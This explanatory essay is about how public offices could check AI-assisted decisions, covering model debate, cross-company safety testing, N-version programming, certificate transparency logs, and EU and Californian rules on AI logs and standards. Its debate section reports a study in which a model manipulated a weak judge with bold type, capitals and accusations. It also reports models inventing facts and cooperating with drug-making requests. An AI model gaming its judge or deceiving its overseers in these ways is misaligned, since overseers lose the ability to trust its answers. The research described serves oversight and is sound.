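A proof checker leaves people only the question of whether the formal statement means what they think it means. Similarly, when an office turns a regulation into a program, a lawyer has to confirm that the program follows the regulation, for example, that it counts wages toward the month in which the claimant earned them. But the lawyer needs to do this only once for each version of the rule, and the office can then apply the program to every claim. If the office also publishes the program, claimants and journalists can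 run it themselves.

Public decisions admit such checks to the extent that they depend on calculations and recorded facts. Most decisions are a mixture:

| Decision | What software can check | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Housing benefit | Whether earnings in each month were under the limit | Whether the payslips are genuine |
| Market-stall licence | Whether an unpaid fine matches both the name and the date of birth | Whether the court's record is right, if the applicant disputes it |
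| Disability support | Whether the medical reports are recent and contain the passages quoted | How far the condition limits daily life |
| Research grant | Whether the applicant is eligible and the budget adds up | Whether the project deserves the money |

In the housing benefit case, a short program given the payslips would have assigned €900 to each month and shown that the claimant was under the limit. The office would not have needed a better checking model or a larger panel. But someone has to know in advance that the payslips matter. If an office gives its software only the March payment, even a correct program will produce the wrong answer.

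### Debate between models

The person making the judgements in the table's last column may know less about the subject than the AI system does. Debate is a proposal for such situations. Two models argue for opposite answers, and a person or a weaker model decides between them. The hope is that each side will expose the other's mistakes.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate 10 little-known scientific and technical topics. Each side had three turns of up to 100 words. Human judges chose between a true and a false statement before and after reading a debate, and their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Accuracy didn't improve when a single model argued for one assigned answer and replied to the judge's questions.

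The gain is encouraging, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers had also arranged for about half the judges to start with a mistaken belief about the topic, which left plenty of room for improvement. A weighted vote combining several people's judgements worked better, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

AI judges mostly didn't benefit. In one comparison, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall could be due to chance. These models started much higher than the people did, so they had less to gain. Adding more AI judges didn't significantly help. When copies of one model discussed a case, an outnumbered judge gave in to the majority more often when it was right than when it was wrong. The opposite happened in panels of different models, which is a point in favour of mixing them.

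Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, found a clearer benefit for AI judges on programming problems and logic puzzles. One copy of a model proposed a solution, another copy criticised or endorsed it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. Compared with letting the first copy defend its solution unopposed, adding the critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of the five model combinations tested, mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions.

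In the three successful combinations, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge checked the critic's points for itself. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the criticism without testing it. Five combinations are too few to establish a rule, and the three successes also involved the most capable models. Still, the explanation fits how the best critics worked. They gave the judge something it could check, such as an input on which the proposed program would fail. In a benefit case, a critic could do the same by pointing out that the January payslip shows €900, rather than saying that the refusal seems harsh.

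Elasky and colleagues also found that a single critique provided nearly all the benefit, and that further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that an extra round did help a weak judge when debate was part of a model's training. But the judge was easily swayed, and the model defending its answer began to use bold type, capital letters and accusations against its opponent. An office trying debate could start with one written critique and require it to cite a document that officials can open.

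### When companies test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's publicly available models and published the results in August. Each company's researchers were looking for faults in how the other's models behaved, not trying to confirm individual answers.

OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Each company relaxed some of its models' external safeguards so they wouldn't interfere with the tests. OpenAI found that the Claude models were good at following their operator's instructions when a user tried to override them. The Claude models also declined to answer up to 70% of questions designed to provoke invented facts, while OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini declined less often but made up more. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025)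 reported that Anthropic found GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini more willing than o3 to cooperate with misuse, including requests for instructions on making drugs.

Such an exchange helps mainly because another company will think of different tests. Anthropic argued that no single team can explore all the useful tests, according to VentureBeat. OpenAI noted that Anthropic's tests covered some areas outside OpenAI's own research priorities, such as whistleblowing. A developer's staff probably write tests for the failures they already have in mind, so a model can pass all of them and still fail in ways nobody at the company considered.

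The exercise also exposed a problem with using one model to grade another. An automated grader scored the Claude models somewhat lower than o3 and o4-mini at resisting attempts to extract forbidden content. When OpenAI's researchers read a large selection of the apparent failures themselves, they concluded that most of the gap came from grading errors. In one test, a landlord who despised certain groups asked how to turn them away without breaking the law. The grader passed Sonnet 4, which refused outright, but failed Opus 4, which listed lawful criteria to apply equally to every applicant.

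The results are a poor basis for ranking the two companies. OpenAI cautioned that each company knew its own models better and that the tests weren't designed for exact comparisons. Some of OpenAI's test conversations came from people who had searched for weaknesses in particular models, and the testers replayed them to other models. Such tests can miss weaknesses that only the other company's models have.

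The exchange was useful outside scrutiny because the testers didn't work for the company whose models they examined, had the skill to find faults, and published what they found. But unlike a legally required audit, it depended on both companies' consent. Each company chose its own tests, and either could decline to repeat the exercise. Both also tested general-purpose models in artificial situations, so a welfare office that bought one of those models would still have to find out how it handles late wages.

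## Precedents: independently written software and public certificate logs

Engineers compared the answers of supposedly independent programs decades before language models existed. In N-version programming, N teams write a program from the same specification without talking to each other. Every version receives the same input, and the system uses the answer that most of them give.

Some systems ran only two versions of a program and treated disagreement as an alarm. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, describe the Airbus A310, whose flap controls ran two programs and disconnected if their outputs differed too much. Swedish railway signals turned red if their two programs disagreed. This works when the system has a safe state to fall back on, such as a red signal or, in a welfare office, a claim left open for an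 official.

Some advocates made a more ambitious case for voting. They hoped it would let engineers use less reliable programs and test them less, because if three versions fail independently, and each fails on one input in a thousand, two or more will fail together on only about three inputs in a million.

### Knight and Leveson's experiment

Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption in a study published in 1986. Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students had the same specification and 15 worked examples, and were told not to discuss the project with each other.

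Each program first had to pass a set of 200 random tests. Each set was different, because a common set might have removed the same mistakes from all the programs. The researchers then ran the 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a "gold" program, which had already been through several million tests. Each program produced 241 yes-or-no results per input, and even one wrong result counted as a failure.

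The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the inputs.

To see whether the failures were independent, Knight and Leveson started with each program's own failure rate, p₁ to p₂₇. If failures are independent, the chance that no program fails on a given input is:

P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇)

The researchers used a similar calculation for the chance that exactly one program fails. Subtracting this and the chance that no program fails from 1 leaves the chance that two or more fail together. Across a million inputs, that comes to about 127 joint failures, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), but the actual number was 1,255. The gap was about 100 standard deviations, and the researchers needed 2.33 to reject independence with 99% confidence. Three or more programs failed together on 704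 inputs, and eight failed together on two inputs.

The researchers found 45 faults in the programs, and about half involved two or more programs. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact mathematics but not when a computer rounds its numbers. At least two students checked for only one of the two ways in which three points can lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson attribute these mistakes to gaps in the students' knowledge of numerical analysis and geometry, and don't think ambiguities in the specification caused any of the shared faults. In their preliminary analysis, every shared fault affected programs from both universities.

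### The critics' objections

Most of the criticism came from Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming at UCLA, and his former students. Knight and Leveson quote and answer the objections in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

Critics objected that the results reflected casual classroom programming. Knight and Leveson replied that their programs failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, compared with 27% in an earlier UCLA experiment, though they acknowledged that the UCLA inputs may have been unusually difficult. The critics also stressed that the students in a later UCLA project were paid and worked during a summer without classes. Knight and Leveson couldn't see why that would matter. They thought the real problem was that all the experiments, including their own, had used students instead of professionals.

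The critics presented the rarity of identical faults in the later UCLA project as a different result. Knight and Leveson answer that this doesn't show whether the programs failed on the same inputs, since different faults can make programs fail together. Some of their own programs did so because of apparently unrelated faults in different parts of the code. They found no sign that the UCLA project had tested whether failures were independent. A NASA study in which one of the critics took part did test this, using 20 programs from four universities and methods close to UCLA's, and it also rejected independence.

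Joseph, one of the former students, also disputed what counts as a failure. He argued that a voting system gives a wrong result only if most versions make a similar mistake. If they fail in different ways, no answer gets a majority and the operator knows something is wrong. Knight and Leveson replied that voting is meant to keep the system running, so producing no answer is also a failure. That is right for an aircraft, but Joseph's distinction matters for an office that can stop and ask a person. The exception is when the only possible answers are "grant" and "refuse", because all the wrong versions then give the same answer.

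Knight and Leveson concluded only that voting might be less reliable than predicted by calculations that assume independence. They had tested one small problem and did not claim that voting was useless.

### The same experiment with AI programmers

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 specification to AI coding agents using 23 models and asked each to write the program in three languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests, and the researchers then tested these on a million random inputs. Two or more versions failed on 429 of the inputs, compared with about 115 expected if their failures had been independent.

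The table shows the average number of failures per million inputs. The last column is calculated from the versions' individual failure rates.

| Programmers | One version | Three versions voting | Three versions voting, if failures were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, 1986 | 702 | About 40 | About 1 |
| AI agents, 2026 | 387 | 131 | About 0.3 |

Voting removed about 94% of failures for the students' programs and 66% for the agents', much less in both experiments than if the versions had failed independently. Even the 66% overstates the benefit, because one AI version failed 10,469 times and accounted for more than half of all single-version failures. Voting works well against a single bad program, but longer testing would also have exposed that program.

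Versions written by different models or in different programming languages often failed on the same inputs. Among the 21 AI versions that failed at least once, 121 of the 210 possible pairs failed on exactly the same inputs. The most common mistake was in finding the smallest circle that contains three points. Many versions instead calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger than necessary.

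This is only one programming problem, and its specification has been public for decades, so the models may have seen it in training. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar result in a broader study, in which 12 models wrote programs for 224 competition problems. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the improvement expected if the programs had failed independently. When all five programs came from the same model, the figure was 24%. Changing the prompt made almost no difference.

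### What carries over to panels of AI models

Keeping the programmers apart didn't make their failures independent, and experiments on AI panels have found that models from different companies don't fail independently either. People or models working separately tend to go wrong on the harder parts of a problem, and AI models also learn from overlapping text.

Employing three teams of programmers is expensive, so voting among their programs' outputs had to bring a large improvement to be worthwhile. A second AI model costs so little that even a modest improvement may justify it, provided the office doesn't use the vote as a reason to stop checking.

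An office also has a harder time measuring the improvement. Knight and Leveson could test a million inputs because the gold program gave them the right answers. No such program exists for most benefit claims, so officials have to establish the right answers themselves. The faults Knight and Leveson corrected also stayed corrected, whereas an office usually can't fix a mistake it finds in a supplier's model, and the supplier may replace the model with one that makes different mistakes.

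The office's task is easier in one respect, because it can tolerate a higher error rate than aviation can. Aviation rules require failures of critical systems to be so rare that engineers aim for no more than one in a billion hours of flight. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't establish independence at that level. A welfare office that wants to keep wrong decisions below 1% doesn't need to assume independence, because it can measure the panel's joint errors on a sample of a few thousand claims.

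### DigiNotar and the problem of false certificates

The other precedent is public certificate logs. When a browser opens a bank's website, the site presents a certificate, which is a statement that a particular public key belongs to that web address, signed by a company called a certificate authority. Each browser has a list of authorities it trusts. An authority on the list can generally issue certificates for any address, so one insecure authority can put every website at risk.

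DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority whose customers included the Dutch government. Fox-IT's investigation report, *Black Tulip* (2012), describes how an intruder entered the company's network in June 2011 and issued the first false certificate on 10 July. DigiNotar noticed nine days later and revoked the false certificates it knew about, but missed one for Google's addresses. Attackers used that certificate to intercept the traffic of roughly 300,000 people, nearly all of them in Iran.

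The attack became public on 28 August, after a Gmail user saw a warning in Google's Chrome browser and posted about it. Chrome had an extra check on certificates for Google's sites. Most other website owners had no such protection and no way to learn that a distant company had issued a certificate in their name.

Fox-IT couldn't determine the full damage from DigiNotar's own records. The company generally kept its logs on the servers the intruder controlled, and Fox-IT found signs of tampering. It identified 531 false certificates but couldn't rule out more, so nobody could safely rely on any certificate from the affected systems.

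### How a public certificate log works

Certificate Transparency moves the record out of the authority's hands. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, describe the procedure:

1. Before issuing a certificate, the authority can send a draft to one or more public logs.
2. The log returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to add the certificate within a fixed period.
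3. The website sends the timestamp to visitors' browsers with its certificate. A browser can refuse a certificate that has no timestamp.
4. Monitors read every new entry. A monitor working for a bank looks for certificates for the bank's addresses that the bank didn't order.

The log is append-only, meaning that the operator may add entries but not change or remove them. Outsiders can check this because the log stores its entries in a hash tree (also called a Merkle tree). This is the tree for a log with four certificates:

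```
             root
           /      \
        H12        H34
       /   \      /   \
     H1     H2  H3     H4
```

H1 is the hash of certificate 1, H2 is the hash of certificate 2, and so on. H12 is the hash of H1 and H2 joined together, and H34 is made the same way from H3 and H4. The root is the hash of H12 and H34 joined together. The log's operator signs and publishes the root.

Suppose someone wants proof that certificate 3 is in the log. The log supplies H4 and H12. The person computes H3 from the certificate, combines it with H4 to get H34, and combines H12 with H34 to get a root. If this matches the published root, certificate 3 is in the log. The proof needs two hashes from a log of four certificates and 20 from a log of about a million, because doubling the number of certificates adds one level to the tree.

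If the operator later replaced certificate 2, H2 would change, and so would H12 and the root. Anyone who had kept the old signed root could prove that the log had changed. When the log grows from four certificates to eight, the new root is the hash of the old root joined with one hash for the four new certificates. The operator supplies that second hash, so anyone with the old root can also confirm that the first four entries have not changed.

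The design doesn't prevent a dishonest operator from keeping two trees and showing one to the bank and the other to the people under attack. Users could detect this by comparing the roots they receive, but Laurie and colleagues leave the method to future work. Until then, they say, users have to treat each log as a trusted third party. Websites can reduce the risk by getting timestamps from several logs.

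If browsers had required logging in 2011, they would have rejected the DigiNotar intruder's false certificate for Google unless it appeared in a public log, where Google could see it. Google might then have learned of the certificate in July instead of seven weeks later.

### How the logs exposed Symantec

From January 2015, Chrome required logging for "extended validation" certificates, which involve additional identity checks. That September, SecurityWeek reported, Google learned of a logged certificate for google.com that it had never requested. An authority owned by the security company Symantec had issued it. Symantec said that its staff had created the certificate for internal testing and that it had put no users at risk. The company's first audit found 23 such test certificates.

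*Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (Sleevi, 2015) reports that Google then found several more questionable certificates using only the public logs and "a few minutes of work". Symantec looked again and found another 164 certificates for existing addresses and 2,458 for addresses nobody had registered. This is strong evidence for open records, since outsiders quickly found errors that the company had missed with full access to its own systems.

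Google required Symantec to log all its new certificates from June 2016. The logs soon exposed further problems. According to iTnews' *Symantec in another bogus digital certs blunder*, Andrew Ayer, who owned a company that sells certificates, reported in January 2017 more than 100 certificates that Symantec's authorities had wrongly issued since the previous July. Ayer's report, in the public bug tracker of Firefox's maker, Mozilla, lists four certificates for example.com, whose owner confirmed that it hadn't authorised them.

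The logs weren't the only evidence against Symantec. Mozilla's *CA/Symantec Issues* lists many other failures, some of them found by audits or reported by Symantec itself. The 2015 audits recorded, among other problems, that unauthorised employees had access to the certificate-issuing system, and Mozilla did not object at the time.

In 2017, the browser makers agreed to withdraw trust from Symantec's existing certificate system. Google's *Chrome's Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) says the plan followed significant debate and gave Symantec time to move to new, independently operated infrastructure. Chromium's *Symantec Legacy PKI* describes how Chrome withdrew trust in stages, beginning with the newest certificates and the riskiest old ones. A sudden ban would have broken many websites whose owners had done nothing wrong. Mozilla scheduled the last stage in Firefox for October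 2018, three years after the google.com discovery.

### Whether AI records could work the same way

Certificate authorities had a strong reason to use the logs because browsers could reject unlogged certificates. A decision to refuse someone benefits, however, normally takes effect whether or not anyone has logged it. A legislature could change that by making a refusal valid only if the benefits office had entered it in an independent log.

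Even then, the log might not show what the AI system did. A browser checks the same certificate that the log publishes, so an authority can't log one certificate and use another. But an entry about an agent's action is only a description, and like a trace, it can be wrong or incomplete. A signed decision letter would be better to log, because the applicant could check that the letter they received matched the entry.

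Laurie and colleagues note that the same mechanism could log any kind of data. The Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust (SCITT) working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which published their specification, is applying the idea to supply chains. In its design, a supplier signs a statement about a product, such as a list of a program's components. A log service checks the statement against its admission rules, adds it to an append-only log and returns a receipt that can travel with the product.

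An AI supplier could register each version of a model and its instructions in this way. In the housing benefit case, the supplier couldn't correct the instructions about late wages and pretend the correction had been there all along. But as with any signed record, the receipt wouldn't prove that the statement was true or that the office was using that version. Suppliers would have little reason to take part unless customers refused products without receipts.

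Public access is harder to copy for benefit decisions. A website shows its certificate to every visitor, so publishing it reveals little, although Laurie and colleagues warn that logs can expose the names of a company's internal services. A benefit decision contains someone's income and perhaps their medical history. An office could publish only a hash of each decision, adding a random string before hashing so that nobody could guess the contents. The applicant could then confirm that the office hadn't changed the record, but a journalist reading the log would learn little beyond the number of decisions. Model versions, general instructions and test results are better suited to a public log.

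Google could also recognise the false certificate without an investigation, because it knew it hadn't ordered one. A simple program can check every new log entry against the certificates a company has ordered. But a benefit claimant may not know the rule about late wages, and an outsider would need the payslips to see that the refusal was wrong. Some records of AI agents are more like certificates. If a log listed every authorisation that let an agent act for an official, the official's own software could look for authorisations the official had never given. The log could reveal misuse of someone's name, but it wouldn't catch a properly authorised agent that misread a payslip.

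The penalty worked because a few browser makers could make Symantec's certificates useless almost everywhere. No company stands between a welfare office and a claimant in the same way. The closest equivalent is probably a government purchasing body that could exclude a supplier from all public contracts. It would have to be willing to do so even when the supplier's mistakes saved the government money.

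The browser makers also acted without any public mandate. Google, one of the victims of Symantec's errors, found much of the evidence and helped decide the punishment. The process was unusually open, since the debate took place on public mailing lists and Mozilla published Symantec's responses alongside its own conclusions. But the public had no formal say in the decision.

Public authorities played a larger part in the DigiNotar case. The Dutch government withdrew its trust in DigiNotar on 3 September 2011, and most browser makers that hadn't already done so followed. A director acting for the state took charge of the company's operations, and the Dutch telecommunications regulator ended the company's registration as a provider of legally recognised signatures. These powers covered DigiNotar's business in the Netherlands, but Gmail users in Iran still depended on their browser makers for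 protection.

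## Who writes the standards, and who may read the records

AI systems have no equivalent of the browser makers, who could force certificate authorities to use public logs. Industry foundations and standards committees decide what the formats can record, legislatures decide which records are required, and other rules govern who may read them.

### The companies behind the agent protocols

Anthropic created MCP and Google created A2A, but both companies have handed them to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software projects. Its Agentic AI Foundation has run MCP since December 2025, and announced on 17 August 2026 that A2A was moving there too (*A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack*, 2026).

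Voting power in the Agentic AI Foundation depends on the type of membership. The foundation's *Members* page lists Platinum membership at $350,000, which includes a guaranteed seat on the governing board. All eight places belong to Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Gold members pay $200,000 and can stand for a shared seat. Non-profits, universities and government bodies can join free, but free membership carries no vote or board seat.

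In *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story*, board chair Nalley (2026) reported that the foundation had 146 members in February. A technical committee with one representative from each Platinum member reviews proposals for new projects, and anyone can watch its meetings. Members at every level can join the working groups, including one on "observability and traceability" and one on regulation, but Platinum and Gold members chair them. A2A has its own steering committee, and the Agent2Agent project's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Governance* lists eight seats on it, all held by companies.

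A company with a seat on the board can't dictate the text of a protocol, because each project has its own maintainers, who discuss proposed changes in public. Anyone can read the specifications for free. A city's auditor could propose that MCP require clients to log every tool call, instead of only recommending it.

But the auditor would have to persuade people who mostly work for the companies that build and sell these systems. Those companies also want good traces, which help them find faults. Their interests are less likely to match an auditor's on measures such as compulsory signatures, which would burden every developer and mainly help outsiders.

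### Web standards and the US initiative

Two older bodies maintain much of the technology that agents use to communicate over the internet. The IETF writes protocols for moving data between computers, and the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) writes standards for websites and browsers, as well as the Trace Context format that links logs. *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards* (Flanagan, 2026) finds less duplication between their AI projects than one might expect.

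One IETF group is designing a way for publishers to state whether AI systems may use their content. It doesn't try to enforce those preferences or check whether anyone respected them. Another group, Web Bot Auth, is working on a way for automated visitors to prove their identity to websites cryptographically. A website could use that proof to find out who had ignored the publisher's stated preferences.

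People take part in the IETF as individuals, without a membership fee, and its drafts and mailing lists are public. An engineer from an ombudsman's office could therefore argue on the same formal terms as one from Google. But the work can take years, and few public watchdogs can spare an engineer for that long.

The US government has mostly supported standards that industry writes. NIST launched its programme on 17 February 2026, in *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, to promote industry-led standards, community-led open protocols, and research on agent security and identity. According to NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), the agency will look for gaps in existing standards and produce voluntary guidelines. Besides the consultation on agent identity, NIST invited written comments on agent security and planned listening sessions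 on obstacles to adoption in particular sectors.

The initiative is meant to get people to adopt agents with confidence, and its announcement also mentions "cementing U.S. dominance". These aims are compatible with public oversight, since agents with reliable identities are easier to investigate. But a benefit claimant can't use a voluntary guideline to demand a log.

### The European committee for AI standards

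European law gives private standards more force. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, states many requirements in general terms. For example, a high-risk system must have an "appropriate" level of accuracy. JTC 21, a committee of the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC, is writing the technical detail. If the European Commission approves a standard and cites it in the EU's Official Journal, companies that follow it get a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities must presume that they meet the legal requirements the standard covers. Companies can comply in another way, but then they have to demonstrate their compliance themselves.

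The committee's programme includes ISO/IEC 24970, a standard for AI system logging. In the housing benefit case, such a standard could affect whether the log contains the €2,700 figure or only the words "income check failed".

*Bias baked in* (2025), a report by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, identified 143 members of JTC 21. Euronews (2025) reported that 54 came from companies and 24 from consultancies, together 55%, and that 9% represented civil society. Microsoft and IBM had four members each.

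These figures may not describe everyone who works on the standards, because the 143 are at most a seventh of the contributors. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) puts the number of contributing experts at over 1,000, across five working groups and national standards bodies. Still, *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) gives a similar general picture, reporting that academics and civil society groups are free to take part but often lack the money or don't know about the work.

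Critics object that the committee will have to make political choices. Suppose a standard for benefit systems allowed one wrong refusal in a hundred, and most of the errors affected people with irregular wages. Engineers can measure the error rate, but they aren't trained to judge whether 1% is acceptable or whether it matters who is affected. Corporate Europe Observatory fears that industry will settle such questions in its own favour. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, worries that they will be left open in both the Act and the standards, in which case each supplier might decide for itself what counts as "appropriate".

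The European Commission (2025) pointed out in its first reply that consumer groups, trade unions, equality bodies and a children's rights organisation also take part, and that its own officials follow the work unusually closely. Corporate Europe Observatory then complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions.

The European Commission told the European Ombudsman that seven of its officials attend JTC 21 as observers, without voting or drafting. The Commission reviews every finished standard before citing it, and the European Parliament or a member state can object afterwards. But the Commission is not allowed to interfere with a standard's technical content as long as it meets the law's requirements. The Ombudsman closed the case in November 2026 without finding maladministration (*How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026).

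The Commission's answer shows that public bodies make the final decision. It is less convincing about the political choices, because a requirement of "appropriate" accuracy gives officials little basis for insisting on a 0.5% error rate when a standard allows 1%. The Commission also said it held no documents showing the experts' affiliations. Officials who don't know whom an expert works for may not notice a conflict of interest. The Ombudsman's finding concerns the Commission's conduct, so it doesn't establish whether the committee is balanced.

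Outsiders also have trouble following the drafting. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC)'s *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 11* (2025) warns that ongoing projects are confidential. At a later stage, described in ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025), people from member countries can comment on a draft without belonging to a standards body. By then the committee has made most of its choices, but a well-argued objection can still change the text.

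Readers usually have to pay for finished standards too. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) describes a ruling in which the EU's Court of Justice found an overriding public interest in free access to standards that support EU law. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC responded with a legal challenge, because selling standards funds their work. MCP and A2A are free to read, so in this respect they are more open than the standards that support a public law.

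JTC 21's schedule has already affected people's rights. The main duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but the standards weren't ready. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives this as one of the reasons for delaying them. If the standards process fails, the Commission can write its own rules, called common specifications.

### Logs, marks and the public database in EU law

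Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems, including those that help decide who gets welfare benefits, to keep logs. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor how the system works. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, the Act lists the minimum that logs must contain, including the times of each use and the people who checked the result. It has no such list for benefit decisions.

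Article 19 requires providers, the companies that supply the systems, to keep any logs under their control for at least six months. Article 26 puts the same duty on deployers, the organisations that use the systems. If the housing benefit log is on the contractor's server, the contractor has to keep it. Six months is long enough for a claimant who has three months to appeal, but it may be too short for an auditor who wants to compare a year's decisions or a court that hears the case the following year.

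These duties now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits, hiring and policing, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but the exemption ends on 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities. It covers every copy of an unchanged system if the supplier sold at least one copy before the deadline. A welfare office could buy such a system in 2029 and have no duty under the Act to keep logs until August 2030. With agents, people will probably dispute what counts as a significant change, because suppliers often replace the underlying model.

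The rules for marking AI content arrived sooner. Article 50 requires providers to mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a form that software can detect. The requirement has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026 and to older ones since 2 December 2026. As *AI Agents Under EU Law* notes, it also covers agents that produce content for publication, but the technical details come from a separate code of practice, not from JTC 21. Indicator counted 82 signatories to the part of the code that includes a promise to build a detector. Signing the code doesn't give a company a presumption of conformity, and the Commission can set binding rules if it finds the code inadequate.

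The Act also creates a public database of high-risk systems. Providers must register most systems used in areas such as employment and benefits, and public bodies must register their use of them. Entries on policing, migration and border control go into a section that only authorities can see. The 2026 amendments do not change when the registration article takes effect, but the rules that define a high-risk system start in December 2027, so the database will probably have few entries until then.

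Some systems in these areas escape the high-risk rules because the provider judges that they pose no significant risk, for example when they perform only a narrow procedural task. The law firm Cooley reports that the Commission wanted to drop the registration requirement for these systems, but Parliament and the member states refused. They did simplify the entry, so providers still have to state which exemption they are using but no longer have to summarise their reasons. National authorities can request the full assessment, but a journalist who suspects that an exemption is unjustified now has less information to check it with.

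### California's rules for AI content

California's AI Transparency Act also took effect on 2 August 2026. It applies to generative AI providers with more than a million monthly users. They must put provenance data into the images, video and audio their systems make. This data must include the provider's name, the system's version, the time and a unique identifier. Providers must also offer a free detector that shows the data without revealing personal information about the user. The law doesn't cover text, so it wouldn't apply to a refusal letter.

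From 1 January 2027, large platforms in California will have to tell users about provenance data in the files they host, and may not knowingly remove it. The law addresses a problem The Washington Post found when eight platforms stripped the provenance manifest from its test video.

| Duty | Who must make or keep the record | Who may see it | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: logs of high-risk systems, from 2 December 2027 for benefits | Provider and deployer, for at least six months | Authorities that request them | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
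| EU: marks in AI content, since 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for older systems | Provider | Anyone with a suitable detector | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| EU: entry in the public database, in practice probably from 2 December 2027 | Provider, and public bodies that use the system | Everyone, except for policing, migration and border entries | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
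| California: provenance data and a detector, since 2 August 2026 | Providers with over a million monthly users | Anyone who uses the detector | $5,000 per violation, counted daily |
| California: display of provenance data, from 1 January 2027 | Large platforms | Users | $5,000 per violation, counted daily |

For large companies, the EU limit on fines is the higher of the two amounts. Each member state decides whether authorities can fine public bodies. A welfare office might therefore pay nothing for failing to keep its logs, while its contractor could face a heavy fine for the same failure.

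### What regulators and auditors can see

Regulators have the widest access. National authorities can demand a provider's documents, logs and training data, and can ask for its source code if other ways of checking the system aren't enough. The 2026 amendments gave the AI Office, part of the European Commission, similar powers over systems whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model. The AI Office can inspect business premises, order a company to explain its system and appoint independent auditors. It can fine an uncooperative company up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay, and it must publish its decisions.

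If the housing benefit agent came from the company that made its model, the AI Office would supervise that company and a national authority would supervise the welfare office. The two regulators would have to combine their evidence to see how the March payment led to a refusal. The law requires them to cooperate, but how quickly they do so will depend on staff and money. The European Union has promised the AI Office "adequate resources", subject to its budget.

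Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality commissions, also have access, but they now have to request records through the national authority, which must obtain them from the company if necessary. This spares companies duplicate requests but adds a step for a commission investigating discrimination. The commission keeps any power it has under other laws to ask the company directly.

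Accredited auditors have a limited role under the AI Act. The Act lets approved private firms, called notified bodies, assess certain systems before they go on sale. Among the uses it lists, which include biometrics, benefits, hiring and education, this currently applies only to some biometric systems. The supplier of a benefit system assesses its own product, so no outside auditor has to examine it before it is used to decide claims.

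### Researchers and the Digital Services Act

The AI Act has no special route for researchers, but another EU law offers a working model. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) lets approved researchers obtain internal data from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The procedure has four main steps:

1. A researcher applies to a national regulator and shows that the work concerns a systemic risk, such as harm to elections or children.
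2. The regulator checks the researcher's independence, funding and data security, and whether the project needs the data.
3. If it approves, it sends the platform a request with a deadline.
4. The platform provides the data, or has 15 days to object that it doesn't have it or that access would seriously endanger security or trade secrets. If it objects, it has to propose another way to meet the need.

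The platform can't choose who examines it, and it can't bury an unwelcome finding because researchers must publish their results free of charge. The route opened in October 2025. An older part of the same article gives researchers access to data that is already public, and the Commission has enforced that right. In December 2025, it fined the social network X €120 million, partly for obstructing this access.

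A similar rule for AI could let a university study 10,000 anonymised benefit decisions together with the payslips behind them. Researchers could check the decisions against the payslips to measure error rates, including how often two checking models approve the same mistake. The rule would be harder to run than the DSA's scheme, because thousands of local offices use such systems, while only a few dozen platforms are large enough to fall under Article 40. Regulators could start with the suppliers that serve the most offices.

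### What people can learn about their own cases

Someone who disagrees with a decision that relied on a high-risk system can ask the deployer for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Anyone can also complain to the authorities about a breach of the AI Act, but neither right entitles a person to a copy of the log.

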